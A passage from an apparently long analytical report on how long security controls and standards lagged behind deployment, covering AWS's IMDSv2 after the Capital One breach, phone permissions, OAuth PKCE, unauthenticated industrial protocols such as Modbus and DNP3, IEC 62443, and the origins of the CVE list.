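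Amazon blamed Capital One's configuration. Its cloud security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told Senator Ron Wyden that the firewall's permissions were probably broader than the bank had intended, according to CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies*. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame and asked the FTC to investigate whether it had broken the law by leaving the weakness in place, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a statement from Wyden's office.

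The senators had good evidence that Amazon knew about the problem. CRN's *Security Researcher Warns Amazon Web Services Security Prone To Dangerous Lapses* (2014) reported that the researcher Andrés Riancho had demonstrated a tool for exploiting Amazon's cloud at that year's Black Hat conference. CIO Dive adds that another researcher notified AWS in August 2018 and recommended precautions like those of Google and Microsoft. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that, according to the senators, Google made protection mandatory in 2013 and Microsoft did so in 2017.

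It is less clear that copying Google would have saved Capital One. Google's metadata service requires each request to include an extra line of text, called a header, which stops an attacker who controls only the request's address. But AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* notes that firewalls of this type usually pass on all the headers they receive, so an attacker could have included the right one. Amazon had an interest in making this argument, but it is technically sound. Google's protection also had a gap, because some older addresses for its metadata service did not require the header, as GitGuardian's *Legacy metadata endpoints should not be explicitly enabled* explains. Google kept those addresses running until 30 September 2020, according to Google Cloud's *v0.1 and v1beta1 metadata server endpoints deprecation*.

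AWS released a new version of the service, IMDSv2, in November 2019, less than four months after Capital One's announcement. A program now has to begin with a PUT request, a type normally used for storing data. The service replies with a secret token, and the program includes that token in every later request. AWS chose this design for three reasons:

- Misconfigured firewalls very rarely pass on PUT requests, so most outsiders can't get a token.
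- Other kinds of relay usually add a header giving the original sender's address. The service refuses to issue a token when it sees that header.
- The reply containing the token expires after one step across the network. If the server has been misconfigured to forward traffic, the reply disappears before it reaches the attacker.

AWS also left the old version on because customers' programs used it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists the steps that followed. Amazon's own version of Linux began to require IMDSv2 in March 2023, and servers started through the website's quick-start menu followed in November. In March 2024, AWS (2024) let customers make IMDSv2 the default for all new servers in an account. AWS planned to make it the default on newly released types of server from mid-2024. When a customer makes IMDSv2 compulsory for new servers, older servers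 that allow the first version continue to allow it, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*.

In 2022, 7% of servers required IMDSv2, and 21% did in 2023, according to the 2023 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*. The figure rose to 32% in September 2024 and about half in 2025. In 2024, 42% of servers started in the previous two weeks required IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

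Compatibility explains only part of the delay. Datadog found that 70% of servers had used only the new version for two weeks. The owners of more than a third of all servers could therefore have switched off the old version without affecting their programs, but had not done so.

### Standards that work across cloud providers

No cross-vendor standard for cloud permissions is in general use. Permission to read a stored file is called `s3:GetObject` on Amazon's cloud and `storage.objects.get` on Google's, and Microsoft has a third name for it. The three companies also have different rules for combining permissions, so a customer who moves from one cloud to another must rewrite its policies.

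The industry consortium OASIS released XACML, a general standard language for access policies, in February 2003, three years before Amazon opened S3. The big cloud providers still each built their own system. They had little to gain from a shared one, since each writes and enforces the rules for its own service.

Login does have a shared standard, because a company's own login system has to communicate with the cloud provider's. All three providers accept SAML 2.0, an OASIS standard from March 2005 that lets an employer confirm an employee's identity to the provider. A company can therefore use one staff list everywhere, but it still has to set permissions separately on each cloud.

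Neutral guidance took longer to arrive and is much less specific than a policy language. In September 2011, NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-145, which defines cloud computing and its main types but contains no access rules. ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard published in December 2015, adds security advice for cloud services to an existing general standard. It also introduces seven new controls, one of which is that the provider and customer should agree who is responsible for what. That question was central to the Capital One dispute four years later. NIST published SP 800-210, a guide specifically to cloud access control, in July 2020, nearly ten years after the IAM preview.

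### Permission to use a phone's data

Early Android phones displayed a list of everything an app would be able to use, such as contacts, text messages and location, before the owner installed it. The owner could accept the whole list or go without the app. On the iPhone, an app needed the owner's permission to use location but not to read the address book. Apple relied on its staff to review each app before it reached the store.

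Android's permission warnings and Apple's app review both failed to stop some apps from misusing their access. In August 2010, security researchers found FakePlayer, an Android app that posed as a media player and sent text messages to premium-rate numbers. Users had installed it even though Android warned them that it could send texts. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Berkeley, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission list when installing Android apps. Apple had approved the iPhone app for the social network Path, but in February 2012 a developer discovered that it was copying users' entire address books to Path's servers.

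Apple promised within days to require permission for contacts. iOS 6, released on 19 September 2012, added this requirement and also applied it to calendars, reminders and photos. Google made a similar change in Android 6, released in October 2015. Since then, apps have had to request permission for sensitive data at the time they use it. For example, a messaging app might request access to the microphone when the phone's owner first tries to record a message. The owner can see why the app needs it, and can refuse and still use the rest of the app. But the system doesn't control what an app does with data after the owner grants access, so an app that gets the address book for a good reason can still copy it.

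Apple could also get its change onto phones faster because it sends updates directly to every iPhone. In June 2013 it announced that 93% of its users were on iOS 6. An Android update usually has to go through the phone's manufacturer and sometimes the mobile network. By Google's count, Android 6 and later versions did not reach half of Android devices until late 2017. Developers could also delay the change, because an app built for an older version of Android kept the old all-or-nothing list even on a new phone. Google began to limit this in August 2018 by requiring new apps in its store to be built for a recent version.

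### How another app could steal an OAuth code

Phones created a new problem for OAuth. When Dana connected the coaching site Pacer to her running log on Trackbook, Pacer received the one-time code through her browser. If Pacer is a phone app, the browser has to pass the code to the app. Apps made this possible by registering their own type of address, such as one beginning with `pacer:`, which the phone would open in the app. But another app could register the same type of address and might receive the code instead.

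The theft works like this:

1. Dana installs a malicious torch app, which has also registered addresses beginning with `pacer:`.
2. She opens the real Pacer app and connects it to Trackbook. Her browser opens the real Trackbook page, where she logs in and approves.
3. Trackbook sends the code to a `pacer:` address, and the phone opens the torch app instead of Pacer.
4. The torch app sends the code to Trackbook, claims to be Pacer, and receives a token for Dana's running log.

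Pacer's secret would normally prevent step 4. On a website, the secret stays on Pacer's server, but a phone app would have to include it in every copy, and anyone could extract it.

The IETF published a solution, PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), as RFC 7636 in September 2015. It replaces the shared secret with a new one for each login:

1. Pacer generates a long random value, the verifier, and keeps it to itself.
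2. Pacer computes a hash of the verifier, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. If the verifier is v, the hash is SHA-256(v). Pacer includes the hash in its login request.
3. Trackbook stores the hash with the code it issues.
4. When an app presents the code, it must also present the verifier. Trackbook hashes what it receives and compares the result with the stored hash.

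The torch app may have the code, but it doesn't have the verifier, v, so Trackbook refuses to give it a token. Seeing the login request wouldn't help, because that request contained only the hash. The standard also allows an app that can't compute a hash to send the verifier itself in step 2, but an attacker who sees that request can then use a stolen code to get a token.

PKCE proves that the app finishing an exchange is the one that started it, but not that this app is Pacer. The torch app could start its own exchange in Pacer's name, with its own verifier, and gain access if Dana approved. RFC 8252, published in October 2017, therefore recommends that apps use ordinary web addresses where possible, because the phone can check that the app and the website have the same owner. Apple and Google had added this check to their phones in 2015.

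RFC 8252 also requires phone apps to use PKCE and to open login pages in the phone's browser. Many apps had been showing these pages in their own windows, where the app could record the password as the user typed it. Google started refusing logins from such windows in April 2017, six months before the IETF published the RFC.

### The lags for vendor controls and open standards

Cloud lags in the table start from the opening of S3. Phone lags start from the first iPhone, except the lag for Android 6, which starts from the first Android phone. The last column uses the earliest attack on the same weakness: Code Spaces for cloud accounts, the March 2019 intrusion for the metadata service, Path for the iPhone and FakePlayer for Android. The bucket figures depend on Tafani-Dereeper's rough date for the first breaches.

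| Control or standard | Years from deployment | Years from first matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor controls** | | |
| IAM preview, September 2010 | 4.5 | −3.8 |
| iOS 6 permissions, September 2012 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Android 6 permissions, October 2015 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Block Public Access, November 2018 | 12.7 | over 8 |
| IMDSv2, November 2019 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| **Open standards and guidance** | | |
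| NIST SP 800-145, September 2011 | 5.5 | −2.7 |
| PKCE, September 2015 | 8.2 | unknown |
| ISO/IEC 27017, December 2015 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| RFC 8252, October 2017 | 10.3 | unknown |

RFC 7636 says that attackers had already committed the kind of theft PKCE prevents, but gives no date, so the lag from first attack to standard is positive but can't be calculated. Measuring the lag from deployment is also somewhat unfair to PKCE, because the IETF didn't publish OAuth 2.0 until October 2012. PKCE followed 2.9 years later.

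The median lag from deployment is 7.0 years for the vendor controls and 9.0 for the open documents. The two-year difference means little with so few cases. The table also includes the bucket and metadata repairs partly because they were slow. The documents serve different purposes, and one that defines cloud computing doesn't itself protect accounts.

The advantage of owning the platform shows more clearly in how fast companies responded to public scandals. Apple released a fix seven months after the Path discovery, and AWS released one less than four months after Capital One's announcement. Small groups without a platform can be just as quick, since OAuth's designers fixed its first serious flaw in two months. But they could only publish their fix, whereas Apple could also install its own on most iPhones within a year.

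AWS owned the platform but acted only after a scandal. It released IMDSv2 five years after Riancho's demonstration, and it was slow to make its fixes the default. The safe default for all new buckets came 4.4 years after the optional control. AWS planned to make IMDSv2 the default about 4.6 years after its release, but only on newly released server types.

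## Authentication and security standards in industrial control systems

A water utility may run pumps, sensors and controllers from half a dozen manufacturers, and its engineers have to update or replace each device themselves, often on site. No company controls industrial equipment the way Amazon controls its cloud or Apple controls its phones. Standards bodies began publishing security standards for this equipment in the 2000s, but much of it still accepts commands without authenticating the sender.

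### Why a Modbus controller obeys anyone

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches machinery on and off. The manufacturer Modicon developed the Modbus protocol in 1979 so that other devices could read and change a controller's values.

Suppose a waterworks controller stores a pump's target pressure in a register, which is a numbered memory slot. An operator's computer sends a command to set that register to 3. Over an ordinary network, the command is 12 bytes long and has the seven fields below. *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* and *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b*, both published by Modbus-IDA in 2006, define these fields.

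| Field | Bytes | Purpose | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 2 | Matches the reply to the request | Any number |
| Protocol identifier | 2 | Marks the message as Modbus | 0 |
| Length | 2 | Gives the number of bytes still to come | 6 |
| Unit identifier | 1 | Picks out the receiving device when several share one network address | The pump's controller |
| Function code | 1 | Gives the operation | 6, "write one register" |
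| Register address | 2 | Gives the register to change | The target pressure |
| Register value | 2 | Gives the new content | 3 |

A Modbus TCP command includes a unit identifier for the device that receives it, but has no field for the sender's identity, a password or a signature. The controller checks that it supports the operation, that the register exists and that the value is allowed. If so, it changes the register and returns a copy of the command as confirmation. A command from an intruder's laptop can be identical to one from the operator. Jhan and Sun (2023), in *Enhancing Modbus TCP Protocol Security with eBPF Technology*, conclude that any device that follows the protocol can take control.

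The older version of Modbus, which runs over serial cables, adds an error check to each message. The check detects bits garbled by electrical noise, but it can't detect forgeries because anyone can calculate the correct check value from the message.

### From isolated cables to ordinary networks

The design made sense in 1979. Modbus ran over dedicated cables inside a plant, and on each cable one device, the master, started every exchange and the others only answered. Any command on the cable therefore came from the master. An intruder would have had to enter the building and connect to the wiring, and anyone with that access could damage the equipment more easily by hand. Engineers also put safety and reliability first, as *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) explains. A password can undermine both if it keeps an operator from stopping a machine in an emergency.

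In March 1999 an engineer at Schneider Electric, which by then owned the Modicon brand, published a way to send the same commands over ordinary computer networks (Swales (1999), in *Open Modbus/TCP Specification*). Plants could now use cheap office network equipment, and managers could follow production from their desks. Older controllers could join the network through a gateway, a device that receives a command from the network and repeats it on the serial cable. Someone in another city could now reach an unaltered controller from 1985, and it would carry out commands from the gateway just as it had from the master.

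The 2006 guide to Modbus over networks offers an optional defence in which a device keeps a list of permitted network addresses and refuses connections from all others. This stops an intruder who connects from an unlisted address, but one who takes over a listed computer can still send any command.

Other industrial protocols also began without authentication. They include DNP3, which came out in 1993 and became the main protocol of North American electricity and water utilities, and the protocol that Siemens used for its S7 controllers.

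### Four incidents between 2000 and 2015

In early 2000, Vitek Boden used a laptop and a radio transmitter to send commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. He had worked for the contractor that installed the system, and the local council had turned him down for a job. The stations accepted his commands as if they came from the control centre, and raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* puts the volume at one million litres, while other accounts give 800,000. Authentication would probably have stopped him, provided someone had cancelled his credentials when he left the contractor.

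In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. The worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, but the operators had an analogue backup, and the reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year. Authentication on the controllers would have made no difference, because Slammer was not aimed at the plant and sent no commands to its machinery.

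Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in June 2010, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. It did so by changing the speed of their motors through Siemens S7 controllers, according to *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026). The plant was not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks. It also replaced part of the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. The malicious instructions therefore came from a workstation that the controllers already trusted, according to Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026), so checking the workstation's identity would not have stopped them.

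On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. They used stolen logins for three regional electricity companies to open circuit breakers from the operators' own computers. Because the commands came from machines authorized to send them, a second check on people logging in from outside, such as a one-time code, would have been more useful than authentication on the breakers.

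So of the four, only Maroochy closely matches the weakness in Modbus, and even there the attacker was a former insider. A direct match came much later, in 2024, when malware called FrostyGoop sent Modbus commands that turned off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings, according to *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025).

### The first standards

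The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association of control engineers, formed a security committee called ISA99 in 2002. The committee's first standard, published in October 2007, defined terms and general concepts but contained no technical requirements that a buyer could test a product against. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the committee's series of standards, now called IEC 62443. The IEC published part 3-3, with requirements for whole control systems, in August 2013, and part 4-2, with requirements for individual products, in February 2019.

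The North American electricity grid got rules sooner. Its reliability organisation, NERC, adopted a temporary security standard in August 2003. After a blackout that month, the US Congress passed a law in 2005 that made reliability standards enforceable. In January 2008 the federal energy regulator approved NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and compliance deadlines ran into 2010.

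The CIP standards required grid companies to list their critical computers, put an electronic perimeter around them and control access to it. They did not require breakers to check who had sent a command. The first version also exempted much of the equipment that communicated only over serial lines. The exemption was defensible because such equipment is harder to reach, but it gave companies a reason to keep old connections instead of replacing them with modern ones that could be secured.

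NIST published a draft of SP 800-82, its guide to control-system security, in 2006 and the final version in June 2011. The guide is voluntary for private companies.

### Adding authentication to DNP3 and Modbus

These documents say what a secure plant needs, but a controller can authenticate a command only if its protocol has a way to do so. The engineering association IEEE included one in its DNP3 standard in 2010. When a control centre tells a substation to open a breaker, the exchange works like this:

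1. The control centre sends the command.
2. The substation device holds the command and replies with a random number.
3. The control centre combines the command, the random number and a secret key that both sides hold, and sends back the result of a calculation on all three.
4. The device does the same calculation. It opens the breaker only if the two results match.

An intruder without the key can't produce the right result, and replaying a recorded exchange doesn't help because the random number is different each time. The messages are not encrypted, so an eavesdropper can still read them. IEEE replaced this version with an incompatible one in 2012, so utilities that had adopted it early had to upgrade again.

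Modbus did not get a security standard until 2018. The Modbus/TCP Security specification is dated July 2018, and the Modbus Organization (2018) announced it that October. It leaves the old commands unchanged and sends them through TLS, the encryption that protects websites. On the web, usually only the server has a certificate, but in Modbus/TCP Security both the controller and the computer sending the command present one, according to the Modbus Organization's *Modbus Security*. The sender's certificate can also state a role, such as "operator" or "maintenance", which the controller can use to decide whether to allow the command, so the standard provides authorization as well as authentication.

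The original form of Modbus, which runs over serial cables, still has no security standard after 47 years. A group led by researchers at Pengcheng Laboratory in China proposed a security protocol for it in August 2026, but the proposal is a draft (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Modbus Serial Link Communication Security Protocol Reference Specification and implementation guide*).

### What IEC 62443 requires

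Under IEC 62443, a plant's owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and controls the connections between them. The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone. A waterworks might set a high level for the equipment that doses chlorine and a low one for a screen that only shows how full the reservoir is.

There are four levels, each defined by the attacker that the zone should withstand. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The requirements fall into seven groups, which include data confidentiality, system integrity and keeping equipment available. The table shows what part 3-3 requires for authentication.

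| Level | Attacker | People | Programs and devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who misuses the system casually or by accident | Must log in | No requirement |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple methods and general skills | Each person has their own identity | Must authenticate |
| 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A second factor when logging in from an untrusted network | Each has its own identity |
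| 4 | As level 3, with extensive resources | A second factor on every network | As level 3 |

At level 1, a controller may accept commands from any program or device. From level 2 upward, plain Modbus doesn't meet the requirement by itself. An owner can still keep an old controller in such a zone by compensating for the weakness, for example with a device in front of it that authenticates senders.

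The security levels in IEC 62443 are hard to apply consistently because their definitions use vague terms, such as "moderate resources", whose meaning auditors have to guess. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) gives the example of a teenager who is good at hacking competitions and has free software, a few spare weeks and a basic understanding of Modbus. She could break most manufacturers' proprietary extensions to the protocol, but it is unclear whether she is a level 3 or a level 4 attacker.

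### Flaws in certified products

Wetzels and colleagues also tested how secure real products were. They chose 45 families of industrial products from ten large manufacturers, all used by customers of Forescout, a security company where two of the three researchers worked. They recorded the products' network traffic, took the software apart to see how it handled messages, and looked for basic failures such as accepting commands without authentication. A second person checked every finding.

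Every product had at least one trivial flaw. Forescout began publishing the results in June 2022 as OT:ICEFALL, with 56 flaws, while the later paper lists 53. More than a third of the flaws exposed credentials such as passwords. Only 51% of the devices had any authentication for updates to their built-in software, and 78% did not check a cryptographic signature on the update. Some manufacturers disputed that an insecure option kept for old equipment was a flaw, which affected how these problems entered the CVE list.

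Seventy-four percent of the products had a security certificate under IEC 62443 or a similar scheme. Wetzels and colleagues fault the way certifiers test. Certifiers often confirm that a security feature exists without trying to bypass it. For example, an engineer's program may require a password before it connects to a controller, and the certifier records that the product has authentication. But if the controller itself doesn't check the password, an intruder can write a different program that connects without one. Certifiers may also skip a manufacturer's proprietary protocols because they would first have to work out how these function.

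Forescout sells products that monitor industrial networks, so it stood to gain from finding flaws, and it chose the 45 product families for their popularity rather than at random. But the manufacturers could contest every finding before publication, and they persuaded the researchers in fewer than five cases. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a controller authenticates its commands. Counting certified products would overstate how far the standard has spread.

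### How many controllers check the sender

Nobody knows what share of the world's controllers authenticate commands, because most are on private networks and researchers can scan only the ones that answer over the internet. Owners who leave a controller exposed are probably more careless than most, so these scans may understate the share that authenticate commands.

Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2022), in *Missed Opportunities*, scanned the internet for systems using ten industrial protocols. Only 0.4% of systems using traditional protocols such as Modbus had TLS, compared with 7.2% of those using newer protocols designed with TLS in mind from the start. Of the systems with TLS, 42% still had security problems, such as missing access control.

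More recent evidence is consistent with this but less precise. Umbelino, a researcher at the security-ratings company Bitsight, says that use of Modbus/TCP Security is still very low and that most utilities run DNP3 without authentication. This is 16 years after IEEE standardised a solution and 18 years after security rules for the US grid became law. OPC UA, a newer protocol, has encryption and certificates built in, but scans in 2025 found many servers with security set to "None".

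Siemens added encryption and authentication to its S7 protocol in 2014, but its older S7-300 controllers could not run the update. In 2025, Rodda and Mavroudis found that the S7-300 was still one of the two most common S7 controllers on the internet. Owners are also slow to install available updates. About 1,200 of the Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers exposed to the internet had a flaw that let an outsider run code on them, and that flaw had been public since January 2018.

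Estimates of the number of exposed systems vary:

- Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 devices, using 15 protocols.
- Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 systems in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024.
- Umbelino counts about 180,000 network addresses in a typical month of 2025, for a different set of 15 protocols.

Much of the difference comes from the scanning methods. For Modbus alone, three scanning services produced counts of 54,770, 33,036 and about 6,300, according to a comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center. Some of the apparent controllers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In August 2026, Censys (2026) removed systems from its count after deciding they were probably not real. The trend within one company's data is more reliable than any single total, and neither Censys's nor Bitsight's data shows a clear fall.

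About 70% of the systems in the Censys count are on consumer and mobile networks, often because a cellular modem is the only practical connection at a remote site such as a pumping station. Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of them, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*. The registration record for a modem's IP address lists the phone company, not the utility, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller may have no way to warn its owner.

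Attackers can find them just as easily. On 30 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that intruders were changing the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers at water utilities. Operators lost access and had to run equipment by hand, and residents of some areas had to boil their water. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states and named the MicroLogix 1400 as one of the targets. In August, Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reported another US government warning that attackers were using AI to write scripts against S7 controllers.

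Secure versions of Modbus and DNP3 would not block every way into these systems. Pogorelec reports that more than 80% of exposed industrial systems also run an ordinary service such as a web server. An attacker may be able to get in through that service without sending any industrial commands.

### Lags from deployment and from Maroochy

The table gives each lag in whole years and includes a second possible deployment date, 1999, when Modbus moved to ordinary networks.

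| Event | Years from Modbus, 1979 | Years from Modbus/TCP, 1999 | Years from Maroochy, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC adopts a temporary grid standard, 2003 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| ISA publishes its first ISA99 standard, 2007 | 28 | 8 | 7 |
| US regulator approves the CIP standards, 2008 | 29 | 9 | 8 |
| IEEE standardises DNP3 authentication, 2010 | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| NIST publishes SP 800-82, 2011 | 32 | 12 | 11 |
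| IEC publishes 62443-3-3, 2013 | 34 | 14 | 13 |
| Modbus Organization publishes Modbus/TCP Security, 2018 | 39 | 19 | 18 |
| IEC publishes 62443-4-2, 2019 | 40 | 20 | 19 |
| Most systems in use authenticate commands | 47 so far | 27 so far | 26 so far |

The first standard covering industrial control systems in general was published 28 years after deployment but only seven years after the first attack. The 21 years between deployment and the first attack make the most difference for the early standards. The lag for NERC's temporary standard is eight times as long when counted from deployment as when counted from the first attack, while the lag for IEC 62443-4-2 is about twice as long.

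Counting from 1999 gives nearly the same delay as counting from the Maroochy attack, and 1999 is the fairer deployment date for authentication. For most of the preceding 20 years, few outsiders could reach a Modbus controller, so owners had little need for an authentication standard. The date is approximate because some plants had radio and telephone links before 1999.

Choosing a different attack changes the result even more. Modbus/TCP Security came 18 years after Maroochy but about six years before FrostyGoop, the first of these attacks to send Modbus commands. Measured against FrostyGoop, the standard was early, but it still didn't protect the apartment buildings affected by that attack.

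DNP3 got a standard for authentication 17 years after its release, and Modbus/TCP got one after 19. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) gives dates for two more protocols used in factories. EtherNet/IP got its security extension after 15 years (2000 to 2015), and PROFINET got its security classes after 16 (2003 to 2019). The Modbus Organization announced Modbus/TCP Security in 2018, not in 2008 as the survey states.

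The four waits were similar, at 15 to 19 years, even though the protocols have different owners. The protocols serve many of the same customers, and their owners were responding to the same incidents, so these are not four independent cases.

### How long the old equipment lasts

Industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, according to Umbelino. NIST's guide puts the lifetime of a typical component at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) notes that some equipment stays in use after its manufacturer has stopped supporting it, so its known flaws are never repaired.

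Where old hardware can't run the new protocol, these lifetimes set a minimum for the adoption lag. The Modbus Organization expected the first products with Modbus/TCP Security in 2019, and Schneider Electric's *Modbus Security* (2018) forecast them by 2020. If every controller sold from 2020 onward had used it, and owners replaced their equipment at a steady rate, half of all controllers would use it by 2030 with a 20-year lifetime, or by 2035 with a 30-year lifetime. Those dates are 30 and 35 years after Maroochy.

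Adoption will take longer, because manufacturers still sell controllers that accept plain Modbus and many buyers use it. A new controller often has to work with older equipment that supports only plain Modbus. Even where both ends support the secure version, someone has to issue certificates to every device and renew them before they expire. An expired certificate could cut an operator off from a pump, a more serious failure than the warning a website's visitors would see.

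## How security flaws came to be numbered and tracked

Before owners can replace a vulnerable controller, they have to find out that it is vulnerable. This is much easier if they, researchers and manufacturers use the same name for each flaw. Within weeks of the internet's first large attack, in 1988, there was a team to coordinate responses to attacks, but a shared list of flaws took almost 11 years. The list later grew to include flaws in phones and industrial equipment. It mostly left out flaws in cloud services until 2024, because its rules excluded them.

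### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet. It guessed passwords and exploited weaknesses in common Unix software. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centres. It did no permanent damage.

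Nobody was in charge of the response to the worm. For 72 hours William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two computer scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA, passed information between the universities that were analysing it. *Computer Security*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Scherlis then wrote a memo proposing a permanent response team. Claims Journal (2015) reports that a DARPA deputy director and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to start one on 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared.

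DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 13 December. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, later warned about the phf web script and about intruders recording network traffic. DARPA could move quickly because it sponsored the institute that housed the centre and needed few other people to agree.

CERT/CC numbered its warnings rather than individual flaws. One warning could cover several flaws, and CERT/CC wrote warnings only about serious or widespread ones, so its work does not count as a flaw-tracking process.

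### One flaw with three names

By the late 1990s, companies were selling scanners, which test a network for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when traffic resembles a known attack. Every product had its own list of flaws. MITRE, a non-profit company that works for the US government, used several of these products on its own network and could not match the entries on one list with those on another.

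*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), written at MITRE, described how the same flaw could go by different names. One example was a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files between computers, that let intruders reach files by guessing an identifier. One company called it "nfs-guess", another called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT/CC covered it in a warning entitled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Somebody had to read all three descriptions to work out that they concerned the same flaw. It was also unclear how many NFS flaws existed. One scanner made 13 checks for them, one database had 20 entries, another had four, and CERT/CC had issued six warnings.

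Matching every pair among N lists takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so 20 lists need 190. Matching each list to one shared list instead takes only 20.

None of the existing databases could serve as the shared list. Some of the most complete were under copyright, and others covered only flaws that a particular product could detect. Mann and Christey proposed a new public list in which each entry would have only a name and a short description. They left out severity ratings and categories because experts did not agree on those. They pointed out that Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

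They presented the idea at a workshop in January 1999. MITRE had a draft list of 663 flaws by 28 April, and an editorial board of toolmakers, academics and other specialists first met on 9 May, according to *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999). The board, which originally had 19 members according to the CVE Program's *History*, voted on each entry. CVE opened to the public in September with 321 entries, fewer than half as many as the draft. The phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067.

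Some toolmakers hesitated to adopt CVE. In October 1999, Marcus Ranum, who worked on an intrusion detection product, wrote that he probably wouldn't adapt it to CVE without "a huge demand" (quoted in Doty, 1999). But by December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with CVE.

The board also had trouble agreeing on what a flaw was. Some organisations considered running a web server normal, while others considered it a serious breach of their security policy. The board used "exposure", the E in CVE, for a condition that could help an attacker but was not itself a flaw. Default passwords were another difficulty because there were potentially hundreds. A draft rule of August 1999, archived by the CVE Program (1999), would have combined flaws into a single entry when they were too numerous to list individually.

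### From report to patch

MITRE wrote every CVE entry itself until 2016, when it could no longer keep up. That October the programme began requiring its CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), most of them software makers, to publish entries for the flaws within their scope. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), the number of CNAs rose from 24 in 2016 to 408 in September 2024. Records published per year rose from 6,457 in 2016 to 28,961 in 2023.

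Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, shows how the process works. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to keep a log of events. If a logged message contained a certain kind of web address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker could therefore take over a server that logged searches by typing such an address into its search box.

1. **Report.** On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about the flaw.
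2. **Assignment.** Apache is the CNA for its own software. It reserved the number CVE-2021-44228 on 26 November, while the flaw was still secret.
3. **Record.** Details leaked on 9 December, and Apache published the record the next day. A record gives the affected product and versions, the type of flaw and a link to a public description.
4. **Severity score.** The flaw received 10.0, the highest score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on questions such as whether an attacker can strike over the internet, whether they need to log in first, and how much they can read, change or shut down.
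5. **Patch.** Apache released version 2.15.0 on 10 December. This repair turned out to be incomplete, so Apache assigned a second number, CVE-2021-45046, and released version 2.16.0 on 13 December.

Administrators could tell from the second number that the first update was not enough. Many other companies' products also contained Log4j. CVE gives a flaw in shared code a single number, so all these companies could refer to the same flaw in their own warnings, and administrators could search for that number across all the products at once.

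A severity score is not compulsory. Since June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added scores to some records that lack them.

A flaw can get onto the list even if the software's maker refuses to number it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the maker 72 hours to respond once a flaw is public. If the maker refuses or doesn't respond, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is real. If it is, the Root must have another CNA number it within a further 72 hours.

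### Why cloud flaws had no numbers

Companies that used Log4j had to install the update themselves. But a cloud provider can repair a flaw in its own service once for everybody, and customers may never hear about it. A message archived at the CVE Program (2002) shows that by February 2002, four years before Amazon opened S3, the working rules of CVE's editors already excluded flaws specific to one online service.

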